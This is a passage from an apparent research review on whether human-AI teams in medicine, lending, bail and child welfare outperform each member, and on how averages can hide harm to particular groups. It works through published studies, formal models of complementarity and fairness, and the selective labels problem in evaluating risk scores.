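The gap also depends on the disease. Some studies found similar or higher accuracy on skin of colour for tinea versicolor, a fungal infection that changes the skin's pigment. In Groh and colleagues' experiment, dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right 20 percentage points less often on dark skin for Lyme disease and 18 points less often for atopic dermatitis (eczema). But they diagnosed lichen planus more accurately on dark skin, where it often looks violet. An average gap therefore depends on which diseases the researchers chose, and it may differ in a clinic that sees a different mix.

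Studies of AI for skin cancer test the AI alone more often than they test clinicians using it. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a 2026 review, found only one set of results for dermatologists assisted by AI. Regulators have had to decide without such evidence. *Man, Machine, or Both?* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first AI device for detecting skin cancer in primary care in 2024, while warning that data on its sensitivity for Fitzpatrick types IV to VI were limited. Pham and colleagues ask researchers to publish results by skin type and to measure how well clinicians perform with AI, as well as how well the AI performs alone.

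The benefit of AI to clinicians can differ even between patients who have a disease and those who don't. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* (2025), three radiologists checked children's abdominal X-rays for a condition in which part of the small intestine slides into the colon.

| | Affected children correctly identified | Unaffected children correctly cleared |
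|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 49.7% | 77.1% |
| Radiologists with AI | 47.6% | 93.0% |
| AI alone | 81.7% | 81.7% |

With the AI's advice, the radiologists raised false alarms for many fewer healthy children, but they did not detect more of the sick ones and still missed about half of them. Much of the improvement came from one radiologist, who correctly cleared only 55% of healthy children without AI and 37.6 percentage points more with it. Three radiologists are too few to say what radiologists in general would do.

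### Which clinicians benefit?

The review by Liu and colleagues found that inexperienced clinicians gained most from AI, but the largest study of individual radiologists did not. If inexperienced clinicians do gain most, hospitals could direct AI to them and to the patients they treat. The radiologist study, *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024), analysed 140 radiologists who read chest X-rays from a set of 324 patient cases, some with AI and some without. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings on a scale from 0 to 100. The study measured the benefit of AI as the reduction in error, where error is the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the reference standard.

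The average benefit was close to zero, but after an adjustment for chance variation, the half of radiologists who benefited more improved by 0.47 points and the other half got worse by 0.36. Radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these effects are modest but not trivial.

Yu and colleagues then tried to use years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools to predict which radiologists would benefit. The radiologists they expected to benefit more improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09. Both confidence intervals ran from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a moderate difference is possible, but none of these characteristics gave hospitals a useful way to predict who would benefit.

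Yu and colleagues found that radiologists who were less accurate without AI did not reliably gain more from it. To avoid regression to the mean, they measured unaided skill on one set of cases and the benefit of AI on another. Suppose two radiologists are equally skilled and AI has no effect on them. By chance, one scores 70% without AI and the other scores 90%. With AI, both score their usual 80%, so AI appears to have helped the first by 10 points and harmed the second by 10. When Yu and colleagues used the same cases for both measurements, they found a strong but spurious relationship between unaided skill and benefit. An evaluator who picks out the patient groups that clinicians diagnosed worst, and then measures the benefit of AI in the same cases, will introduce the same error.

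Small differences in absolute benefit can also mislead. In *Deep learning based automatic detection algorithm for acute intracranial haemorrhage* (2023), physicians looked for bleeding in the skull with and without AI.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians outside radiology | 91.9% | 95.1% | 39% |
| Radiologists | 94.6% | 97.4% | 52% |
| Neuroradiologists | 97.6% | 98.7% | 43% |

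The AI removed a similar share of errors at every level of specialisation. The least specialised physicians gained 3.2 points and the neuroradiologists only 1.0, but the neuroradiologists had few errors to correct, and the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

A radiologist's experience is probably a poor guide to how much AI will help them. Experienced radiologists make fewer errors for the AI to correct, which reduces its benefit, but they may also be better at rejecting wrong advice, which increases it. Years of reading X-rays also don't necessarily teach anyone when to trust an AI. Yu and colleagues did not test these explanations, but they found that the size of the AI's error mattered more than the radiologist's background.

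When the AI's estimate was within 20 points of the reference standard, radiologists improved by 0.68 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, they got worse by 16.8 points, about 25 times the size of that gain. Very large errors were rare, and the pattern was reversed for two of the 15 findings, bacterial pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid). Still, if large errors are concentrated in one group of patients, AI could harm that group whether junior or senior radiologists read the scans. Yu and colleagues could not check this because they compared radiologists and findings, not groups of patients.

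### How radiologists weigh the AI's prediction

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the small average benefit. In its experiments, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, with both or with neither. The reference standard was the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Yu and colleagues' data came from the same programme of experiments, so the two papers are not independent.

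The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates toward the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy. The predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped when the radiologist was uncertain and did harm when the radiologist was confident.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, even though both came partly from the same image. A simplified version of their model describes how such a radiologist updates:

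final odds = odds from own reading × (strength of the AI's evidence)^w

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction is for a patient with the disease than for one without it. A radiologist who gives the AI full weight has w = 1, and one who gives it too little has w below 1.

In a hypothetical example, a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The AI's prediction is four times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for one without. If the AI has detected something the radiologist could not see, the odds should rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If it has only detected the same shadow, the odds should stay at 4 to 1. A radiologist who treats the prediction as new evidence but gives it half weight (w = 0.5) arrives at 8 to 1, or 89%, which is too low if the AI has detected something new and too high if it hasn't.

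The harm from AI advice comes from radiologists counting the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight could not by itself make the advice harmful, because even a small move toward useful evidence is an improvement. Double counting could affect some patient groups more than others. If a harmless change that is common in older lungs misleads both the radiologist and the AI, the AI's agreement will make the radiologist more confident in a wrong diagnosis, mostly in older patients. This is an inference from the model and still needs to be tested with results by age.

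Clinical history, by contrast, did improve the radiologists' diagnoses. They therefore had useful information that the AI lacked.

### When the AI alone is much stronger

The AI in that experiment was an image classifier from 2019, and the systems of 2026 are much stronger. In October, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of a study, published in *Science*, of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. The system asks for information about a simulated patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that MAI-DxO coordinates existing language models and raised their accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

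EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results:

| Right diagnosis | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Each physician worked alone, and all were generalists, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). A team of specialists might have done better on the complex cases. But the system also had a large lead on the emergency cases, so the difficulty of the journal's cases does not fully explain the result.

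If an AI diagnoses 83% of cases correctly, a physician reviewing its diagnoses can correct at most the other 17%. If physicians are right 36% of the time, including when the AI is wrong, then the AI would be wrong and the physician right in only about 6% of all cases (36% of 17%). Physicians would also have to recognise those cases, and overruling correct AI diagnoses would reduce accuracy. On average, physician review may therefore fail to improve the system's diagnoses or even make them worse.

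This average could still hide a benefit to a small group. Suppose the AI is right for 85% of patients in group A, who make up 95% of cases, and 45% of patients in group B, who make up the other 5%. A physician who reviews its answers leaves accuracy unchanged in group A but raises it to 65% in group B. Overall accuracy rises only from 83% to 84%.

By the standard formula, detecting that overall improvement takes about 21,600 cases per arm, while detecting the improvement in group B takes about 93 cases per arm from that group. A study with 1,900 cases per arm would include about 93 from group B, so it would have a good chance of finding the benefit to that group if it reported the group separately. Reporting only the overall result would probably lead to the conclusion that the physician was unnecessary.

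Some systems do have such weak spots. Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, tested a 2024 OpenAI model on 324 images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. The model was significantly less accurate at identifying melanoma on skin types III to VI than on types I and II, in line with the wider gap that Tjiu and Lu found for AI alone. Newer models may not share this weakness.

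However, clinicians may also be less accurate for the groups on which the AI is weak. Physicians were less accurate on darker skin in most of the studies that Ding and colleagues reviewed. Textbooks and training data both contain too few images of dark skin, which could lead clinicians and AI systems to fail on the same patients. A human check would then give the least protection to the patients for whom the AI makes the most errors.

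For the next test of MAI-DxO, Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients interact with the system and researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. This design measures the AI and the physicians separately. To learn whether physicians still help particular patient groups, the researchers would also need physicians who see the system's assessment before deciding, and enough patients in each group to report each group's results separately.

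## Can a team beat both its members on average and still help every group?

A team that beats both its members on average can also help every group, but it does not always do so, as the earlier two-group example showed. Theoretical models help explain when an overall gain leaves some groups worse off.

### A model with two types of case

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into types, which they call regimes. Within a regime, all cases are equally hard for the human and equally hard for the AI. If the human alone has average loss h in a regime and the AI alone has average loss a, the team's loss there is

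team loss = w × h + (1 − w) × a

Here w is the weight on the human, between 0 and 1. The team's loss in any one regime lies between the human's and the AI's, so the team cannot beat both there. It can still beat both on average by giving more weight to different members in different regimes.

In the main example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5, and the loss is how many grades they are off on average. Half the cases are of a type the AI grades better, and the other half are of a type the doctor grades better.

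| Average loss in grades | Human alone | AI alone | Weight on the human | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-stronger cases | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Human-stronger cases | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| All cases | 0.75 | 0.50 | | 0.45 |

The team achieves complementarity because its average loss is 0.45, lower than the AI's 0.50 and the doctor's 0.75. But in cases where the doctor is stronger than the AI, the AI's advice raises the doctor's loss from 0.35 to 0.46.

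In the model, a team that achieves complementarity, meaning a lower average loss than either member, cannot also improve on the human in every regime. The team's loss in each regime is never below that of its better member. If the AI were at least as good as the human in every regime, the team's average loss could not be below the AI's, and complementarity would be impossible. The same argument applies with the human and the AI reversed. Complementarity therefore requires at least one regime in which the human is strictly better than the AI, and in that regime the AI's advice cannot reduce the team's loss below the human's.

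Donahue and colleagues take this result to mean that at least one regime does worse than with the human alone, but their proof shows only that at least one regime does not improve. If the doctors in the example ignored the AI on all cases from regimes where the human is stronger and followed it on all the others, the average loss would fall to 0.275 and no regime would be worse off. A regime gets worse only if the human gives the AI some weight where the AI is weaker. Doctors would find that hard to avoid, since they are not told which regime each case belongs to.

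### When complementarity is possible

If the AI is better on average, complementarity occurs exactly when

(human's average loss − AI's average loss) × average w < Cov(w, a − h)

The left side is how much the team loses by giving weight to the member that is weaker on average. The covariance on the right measures how far the human's weight rises in the regimes where the human has the advantage. In the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The difference a − h is −0.95 on the AI-stronger cases and 0.45 on the human-stronger ones, so the covariance is 0.175. The team beats the AI by the difference between the two sides, 0.05.

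If people give the AI the same weight in every regime, the covariance is zero and complementarity is impossible. In this model, a hospital that trained its doctors to trust the AI equally for all patients would prevent complementarity.

Even with sensible weights, a team can do worse than its better member. Donahue and colleagues give a second example with the same average losses and the same weights, but each member's losses vary less between types of case. The human's losses are 1.0 and 0.5, and the AI's are 0.35 and 0.65. The covariance falls to 0.1, and the team's loss of about 0.53 is worse than the AI's 0.50. Complementarity is thus easier to achieve when performance varies a lot between types of case, but evaluators also look for this variation as a sign of unfairness.

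A team can beat both its members on average but do worse than the human on one type of case, even when the human and the AI struggle with the same type. In another example, the human's loss is 1.48 on the harder type and 0.02 on the easier one, while the AI's is 0.53 and 0.47. The team's average loss is 0.45, but its loss on the easier type is 0.13, compared with 0.02 for the human alone.

A team can perform more equally across regimes without helping in each one. In the main example, the gap between the two types of case is 0.8 for the human, 0.6 for the AI and only about 0.02 for the team. An evaluator who checked only the gap would approve, although part of the narrowing comes from worse decisions on the human-stronger cases. The gap can also widen, even with complementarity. Donahue and colleagues construct a complementary team whose gap is slightly larger than either member's, because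 the AI is better both in the regime where the team's loss is highest and in the one where it is lowest. They prove that if the human is better in one of those two regimes and the AI in the other, the team's gap is no larger than the larger of its members' gaps, whether or not the team achieves complementarity.

### Regimes are not demographic groups

A regime is a type of case, such as a blurred scan or early-stage disease. Most demographic groups contain several regimes, and the losses from the main example give very different results for groups with different mixtures of them.

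| Share of the group's cases that are AI-stronger | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 1.07 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

If men and women both have the 50% mixture, the team beats both its members in each group. If instead men have the 10% mixture and women the 90% mixture, in equal numbers, the overall averages stay the same. But the team now does worse than the human alone for men and worse than the AI alone for women, so complementarity holds overall but in neither group. With these losses, a group gains from advice if more than about 14% of its cases are AI-stronger, and the team beats both members if that share is between about 14% and 59%.

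The result about regimes is therefore weaker than it sounds when applied to groups. It assumes that the team's loss in each regime lies between its members' losses. That is plausible for narrow regimes, but a narrow regime that fails to gain may be a few cases scattered across every group. A failure to gain would be serious if each regime were a whole demographic group, but then the assumption no longer holds, as the 50% mixture shows. The model gives a reason to check each group, and the danger is greatest where one group has most of the cases that the human handles better.

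### Averages over decision-makers

Averaging over decision-makers can mislead in a similar way. Suppose half of a company's planners score 40 alone and half score 60, while the AI scores 50. If the weaker planners copy the AI and the stronger ones ignore it, the average with AI is 55, which beats both the planners' average of 50 alone and the AI's 50. Yet no individual planner using the AI scores higher than both the AI and their own score alone.

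*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tests whether a team can beat both its members on average, in an experiment with 69 people who played games about ordering stock. Some players saw an order suggested by a conventional algorithm, and others also saw a language model's recommendation. Across three games, players with the language model scored 0.534 on average, compared with 0.484 for the better of two alternatives, players without the language model and the model alone.

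Nobody played the same game in both conditions, so the researchers could not measure any one player's gain. Instead, they used the largest gap between two distributions of scores to estimate the minimum share of players who must have beaten both alternatives. The estimates were 60%, 30% and 36% in the three games. The researchers take confidence intervals above zero as evidence that some players gained in every game. But this measure cannot be negative, and with about 20 players per condition in each game, chance alone would usually make it positive. The evidence is much stronger for the game with the 60% estimate than for the other two.

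### When a team can beat both members on the same type of case

Donahue and colleagues justify their central assumption by supposing that the human's final prediction lies between their initial one and the AI's. But a prediction between two others can be more accurate than both. If the true grade is 3, the doctor initially predicts 2 and the AI predicts 4, a doctor who averages the two makes no error.

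*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) compares the team with the better member in each case, which is a stricter standard than beating both members on average. Ferrario proves that a team that always picks one member's answer can't beat this standard, while a team that averages numerical estimates sometimes can. Averaging doesn't help in the same way with the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. If a patient is ill, and the doctor puts the probability of illness at 60% and the AI puts it at 80%, any number between them is less accurate than 80%.

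When each team member has information the other lacks, the probability based on all the evidence can be higher or lower than both of their separate estimates. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) considers a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, using independent evidence. Considered by itself, either flag implies only a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy patients are far more common. Flags from both imply an 83.1% chance.

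Suppose doctors treat only patients who are more likely than not to have the disease. Neither member alone would treat anyone, so all 100 sick patients in a population of 100,000 would go untreated. A team that treats patients flagged by both members would treat 49 of the sick patients and about 10 healthy people, making about 61 errors instead of 100. The team beats both members even though all the patients belong to one regime. If the figures are the same in every demographic group, every group gains.

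Ferrario and colleagues note that discussion can also produce an answer that neither member proposed at first. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, explicitly exclude such discussion from the limits they derive for combining existing answers.

These benefits depend on how much of the AI's evidence is new to the human. People may also count shared evidence twice, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiments did. Amin and colleagues study this mistake in a model of numerical estimates, where precision is the inverse of an estimate's variance. Working through their equations gives a simple condition for advice to make the human's estimates worse:

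AI's precision < (2λ − 1) × human's precision

Here λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the human already has, and the human's precision includes what they knew beforehand. If λ is at most one half, advice never hurts on average. If λ is 0.8 and the human's precision is 5, advice hurts on average when the AI's precision is below 3.

Another reason double counting could harm some groups more than others is that the overlap between the AI's information and the doctor's can vary by group. An AI may have a lot of information that the doctor lacks about patients with long medical records, but for patients who recently arrived in the country, it may have only the scan that the doctor is also looking at.

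### Why well-calibrated confidence is not enough

Following whichever member states higher confidence can fail as a remedy even if both members are perfectly calibrated, meaning that outcomes they give a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) show this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

The following invented example has two groups of 100 patients. The human and the AI give the same probabilities of disease in both groups, and each is perfectly calibrated within each group.

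| Human's probability | AI's probability | Patients in each group | Sick in group A | Sick in group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 40 | 45 |
| 90% | 40% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 45 | 15 | 20 |

If the human and the AI each diagnose disease whenever the probability is above 50%, each alone is right for 75 patients in each group. A team that follows the more confident member is right for 80 patients in group A but only 70 in group B. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same result. If group A makes up 90% of the population, the team is right 79% of the time overall and appears to achieve complementarity, even though it is less accurate in group B than either member alone.

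An evaluator who checked each member's accuracy and calibration within each group would find no difference between the groups. The groups differ in who is right when the human and the AI disagree, which the evaluator cannot see from either member's record alone.

Peng and colleagues prove that the problem affects every fixed rule for turning calibrated probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. They call a rule reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the team's least accurate member. This standard is much lower than complementarity, but the only rules that meet it are those that essentially always follow the same member.

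The proof builds a setting in which a given rule fails. If the rule sometimes departs from the human's answer, the proof constructs cases where those departures are mistakes while both members stay calibrated. It does the same for departures from the AI's answer. Mixing the two sets of cases produces a setting in which the rule is less accurate than either member.

The exception is when a calibrated member gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. Those predictions are always right, so following them is safe even when the other member disagrees. One member can therefore make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious errors, much as automated systems make line calls in tennis. A probability of 95% is not enough, because the cases where the members disagree may be the ones where that prediction is wrong. Certainty is also hard to establish for a small group. A system that makes no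 errors in 100 test cases could still have an error rate of about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

The theorem concerns the worst case and does not imply that combining answers usually fails. Peng and colleagues identify two conditions under which it can succeed. One is that the members' errors are independent, which makes their agreement real confirmation, but nobody can generally ensure independence when a human and an AI look at the same case. The other, more practical condition is having records of both members' answers and the true outcome for the same cases. In the example above, someone who analysed such records separately by group would find that disagreement always means disease in group A and never in group B.

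### How following a fair AI selectively can widen a gap

So far, the concern has been accuracy, but a team can also treat groups less equally than the human alone did, even when the AI's recommendations are fair. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2023) mostly defines fairness as equality of opportunity, which requires that deserving people in each group, such as loan applicants who would repay, have the same chance of a favourable decision.

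| Share of deserving applicants approved (invented example) | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| AI alone | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Human who follows the AI only for group A | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

The AI treats the groups equally, but a loan officer who accepts its more generous recommendations only for group A doubles the gap. Ge and colleagues call a recommendation policy compliance-robust if it cannot widen the gap, whichever recommendations the human accepts. They prove that a policy has this property exactly when it meets three conditions:

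- The AI's own gap is no larger than the human's.
- For every type of applicant in the disadvantaged group, the AI is at least as favourable as the human.
- For every type of applicant in the advantaged group, the AI is no more favourable than the human.

An AI would qualify if it approved 55% of deserving applicants in both groups and met these conditions for every type of applicant. If the loan officer followed it only for group A, the rates would be 55% for group A and 50% for group B. If the officer followed it only for group B, the rates would be 60% and 55%. The gap is 5 points either way, and it can never exceed the original 10.

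This guarantee covers only the gap between the groups, not how much each group benefits. In the table, selective following doubled the gap without lowering approvals for deserving applicants in either group. With the robust AI, an officer who follows it only for group A narrows the gap by refusing more deserving applicants in group A, without helping anyone in group B. An evaluator who wants to help every group also needs to check each group's approval rate for deserving applicants.

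Ge and colleagues also prove that recommendations sometimes cannot be robust, fair in isolation and at least as accurate as the human all at once. Their proof uses an example of the following form. Suppose 90% of one group repay and 10% of another, and the lender knows nothing else about the applicants. A loan officer gives the groups scores of 0.90 and 0.05, for an average squared error of 0.0913. An AI that raised the lower score to 0.10 would be robust and slightly more accurate (0.0900), but it would still favour one group heavily. A fair AI would have to give everyone the same score, and even the best choice, 0.50, would raise the error to 0.25. Ge and colleagues suggest that designers may do better to give up fairness in isolation in such cases, since it doesn't ensure that the team's decisions are fair.

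A designer also needs to know how the human decides without the AI. If the human is already perfectly fair, the only robust policy is to repeat the human's decisions, which makes the advice useless. Otherwise the designer has to estimate the human's behaviour from past decisions, and errors in this estimate weaken the guarantee. Even if every estimate is within 2 points of the truth, the gap could grow by up to 8 points, which is a lot when the original gap is 10.

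Ge and colleagues simulated different tools with data on felony sentencing in Virginia. They estimated how judges decided before the state introduced its risk scores in 2002 and when judges followed the scores afterward. The evaluation covered 170 judges and measured fairness between Black and white defendants. The original tool made decisions less accurate and less fair for nearly every judge. A tool that was fair in isolation improved both on average, but made decisions less accurate for 27% of judges and less fair for 14%. The most accurate tool reduced fairness for 54% of judges. The robust tool improved accuracy and fairness for almost every judge, and fairness declined negligibly for two.

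The judges whose fairness worsened most were more likely to follow a recommendation more lenient than their own policy if the defendant was white. This happened with every tool except the robust one. The simulation assumes that judges would follow a new tool in the same cases as the old one. The robust tool's fairness guarantee does not depend on that assumption, but the comparison with the other tools does.

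### How a group-blind prediction can preserve a biased belief

In the lending example, the loan officer either accepts a recommendation or ignores it. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) instead study people who use a prediction to update their beliefs. They ask whether removing group membership from an AI's predictions makes the resulting decisions fairer.

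Suppose an employer has to estimate the skills-test scores of two applicants who have identical CVs but belong to different groups. People with this CV actually average 71 in group A and 69 in group B, but the employer believes the averages are 75 and 65. An AI that ignores group membership reports the same average, 70, for both applicants. The employer already believed that this was the average across the two groups, so they have no reason to change either estimate, and their estimates still differ by 10 points.

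An AI that reports the two groups' averages separately gives the employer a reason to reconsider. In the model, the difference between the employer's new estimates is

(σ² × believed difference + m × τ² × true difference) ÷ (σ² + m × τ²)

Here m is the number of past results from each group, σ² is the variance of individual scores and τ² measures how uncertain the employer is about each group's average. With σ² = 100, τ² = 25 and m = 12, the expected difference is (1,000 + 600) ÷ 400 = 4 points.

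| Expected difference between the two applicants' estimates | AI ignores group | AI uses group |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 points | 2 points |
| Employer with the AI | 10 points | 4 points |

The policy that produces the smaller difference when the AI decides alone therefore produces the larger difference when a person decides with the AI's help. In this example, using group membership also makes the employer's estimates more accurate, so accuracy and a smaller difference do not conflict.

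The result requires an employer who is mistaken about the groups and willing to learn. Evidence about test scores would not change the decisions of an employer who prefers group A regardless of scores, or who is certain of a false belief. The past results must also be unbiased. If earlier examiners marked group B too harshly, reporting separate averages would pass their bias on to the employer. The law may also forbid using some characteristics, regardless of how it affects decisions.

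Gillis and colleagues report preliminary results from an experiment in which 1,241 people predicted how well others had done on a mathematics test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people. These averages combined men and women in a random half of the conditions and were separate for each gender in the rest. Women had done better than men overall, but participants who saw combined averages predicted the opposite. Those who saw separate averages predicted about equal scores for men and women.

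These overall results fit the model, but a closer comparison suggests a different cause. When Gillis and colleagues balanced the profiles by age and education, participants who saw combined averages rated men and women about equally. Their error seems to have come from misunderstanding how education relates to test scores for each gender, rather than from rating women below men with similar profiles. In this comparison, separate averages moved the predictions closer to women's true advantage, which widened the predicted gap between the genders. An evaluator who measured only that gap would have concluded that the more informative AI made the predictions less fair.

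## What goes wrong when outcomes are recorded only for some people?

A court learns whether a defendant offends before trial only if the judge releases that person, so nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse, and employers with candidates they reject.

In statistics, a potential outcome is what would happen to a person under a given decision, whether or not anyone makes that decision. Every defendant has one potential outcome under release and another under detention, but the court sees only the one that follows the judge's decision. A bail score should predict the outcome under release for everyone, including people judges later detain. Randomising whether judges see the score doesn't reveal that outcome for the people they detain.

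### How a group can look safer than it is

In this invented example, defendants in groups A and B are equally likely to offend if released, but judges release fewer members of group B.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would offend if released (unknown to the court) | 20% | 20% |
| Released by judges | 80% | 50% |
| Offended, among those released | 16% | 10% |
| Would have offended, among those detained (unknown) | 36% | 30% |

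An analyst who counts only released defendants will wrongly conclude that group B is safer, because judges released only the half of group B they considered least risky, and their assessments were partly right. If judges had chosen that half at random, 20% of those released would have offended, and group B would have looked more dangerous than group A. The direction of the error therefore depends on how well judges recognise risk in each group, which the analyst doesn't know.

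Checking a score only against the records of released defendants can make an accurate score look biased. Suppose a score correctly gives every defendant a 20% risk, but among those released, 16% of group A and 10% of group B offended. The score then appears to overstate risk by a factor of 1.25 for group A and 2 for group B. A developer who adjusted the score to fit these records would give group B a risk of 10%, half the true figure.

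### What the records show without assumptions

The records do limit what the true rates can be. In group A, released defendants who offended make up 12.8% of the whole group (80% × 16%), and detained defendants make up another 20%. If none of the detained would have offended, the true rate is 12.8%. If all of them would have, it is 32.8%. The same calculation for group B gives bounds of 5% and 55%.

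The distance between the bounds equals the share of the group that judges detained, so the records are least informative about the group that judges detain most. That distance is 20 points in group A and 50 in group B. Collecting more cases doesn't reduce it, because the new cases also include detained people. Group B's true rate could be anywhere from 27.8 points below group A's to 42.2 points above it, so the records can't show which group is riskier.

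Selective labels also hide false positives more than false negatives. Every release that led to an offence is on record, so the judges' false negatives are known to be 12.8% of group A and 5% of group B. Their false positives, people detained unnecessarily, could be from 0% to 20% of group A and from 0% to 50% of group B. The true figures are 12.8% and 35%, so an evaluator who counted only the recorded errors would wrongly conclude that the judges served group B better.

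Some measures are even harder to estimate, such as a tool's true positive rate, which depends on the unknown total number of would-be offenders. Suppose a tool flags 30 of every 100 members of group B, 10 of whom judges released and 20 of whom they detained. It flagged three of the five released members who offended, a rate of 60%. Across the whole group, the rate could be as low as 9% (3 of 35) or as high as 92% (23 of 25), depending on which detained members would have offended. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) shows how to calculate the tightest bounds for such measures and how to narrow them with assumptions about the missing cases.

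### Giving more weight to the people who were released

The most common assumption is that judges treat people with the same recorded features differently only for reasons unrelated to their risk. Evaluators can then use the outcomes of released defendants to estimate how detained defendants with the same features would have behaved if released.

Suppose group B has 1,000 members. The 400 with short criminal records are all released, and 20 of them offend. Of the 600 with long records, judges release 100, and 30 of those offend. Each released person with a long record represents six people, so the estimated number of offenders is 20 + 6 × 30 = 200, or 20% of the group. In general,

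estimated rate = (1 ÷ n) × sum over released people of (outcome ÷ probability of release)

Here n is the size of the group, the outcome is 1 for an offence and 0 otherwise, and an analyst uses past decisions to estimate each person's probability of release. This method is called inverse probability weighting.

A doubly robust estimate adds a model that predicts each person's outcome:

estimated rate = average over everyone of [prediction + correction]

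The correction is (outcome − prediction) ÷ probability of release for released people, and zero for detained people. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that 20% of people with long records will offend, or 120 of the 600. Of the 100 who were released, 30 offended, which is 10 more than predicted. Their probability of release was one in six, so the correction adds 10 × 6 = 60 offenders. The total is 180, or the correct 30%. The estimate is right if either the predictions or the release probabilities are right. If the predictions had been right and the release probabilities wrong, the corrections would have averaged zero.

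Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, set out three conditions for such estimates:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the potential outcome under the decision that was taken, and a decision about one person doesn't affect another's outcome.
- Exchangeability: the recorded features include everything that influences both the decision and the potential outcome.
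- Positivity: everyone has some chance of the decision that reveals the outcome.

No one can test exchangeability from the records alone. Suppose judges released those 100 people with long records because a relative in court promised to supervise them, which the records don't mention. If 40% of the 500 detained people would have offended if released, the true rate for the group is 25%, but both methods still give 20%. This could happen in group B but not in group A, for example if relatives of group A's defendants rarely attend court or if judges pay less attention to them.

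Positivity can also fail within a single group. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, note that people arrested in New Hampshire for murder or for an alleged violation of a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for release, in which case no released person can represent them. Coston and colleagues suggest leaving out cases where the decision is nearly certain, since nobody needs a risk score for them. That is reasonable for testing a score, but if judges almost always detain a certain kind of defendant in group B, the result no longer describes all of group B.

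Even when all the conditions hold, a low release rate makes estimates less precise. The 20% estimate for group B depends heavily on 100 people, so its 95% confidence interval is about ±5.5 points, compared with ±2.5 if all 1,000 outcomes were known.

### When the decision changes the outcome

Child welfare calls raise a related problem. Every call has a recorded outcome, but some outcomes follow an investigation and others don't. Coston and colleagues used more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County hotline, and the outcome was whether someone reported the child again within six months. For investigated families, this outcome reflects the risk after an investigation, which may have made the child safer. A worker deciding whether to investigate needs to know the risk if no investigation takes place.

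Coston and colleagues show how this affects comparisons between groups, using the example of a school that offers tutoring to students at risk of failing. Everyone who receives tutoring passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring will appear to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flagged received tutoring and passed. Adjusting the model to equalize these apparent false alarm rates would make its predictions less accurate.

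Researchers trained one model on all recorded outcomes and another only on calls that workers did not investigate, to predict the risk if workers did not investigate. Judged against recorded outcomes, the first model looked better, and the second looked poorly calibrated by race. Under a doubly robust evaluation, however, the second model was better, and it was well calibrated for both Black and white families. It had seemed to overstate the risk for Black families because workers investigated them more often, and investigations reduced later reports.

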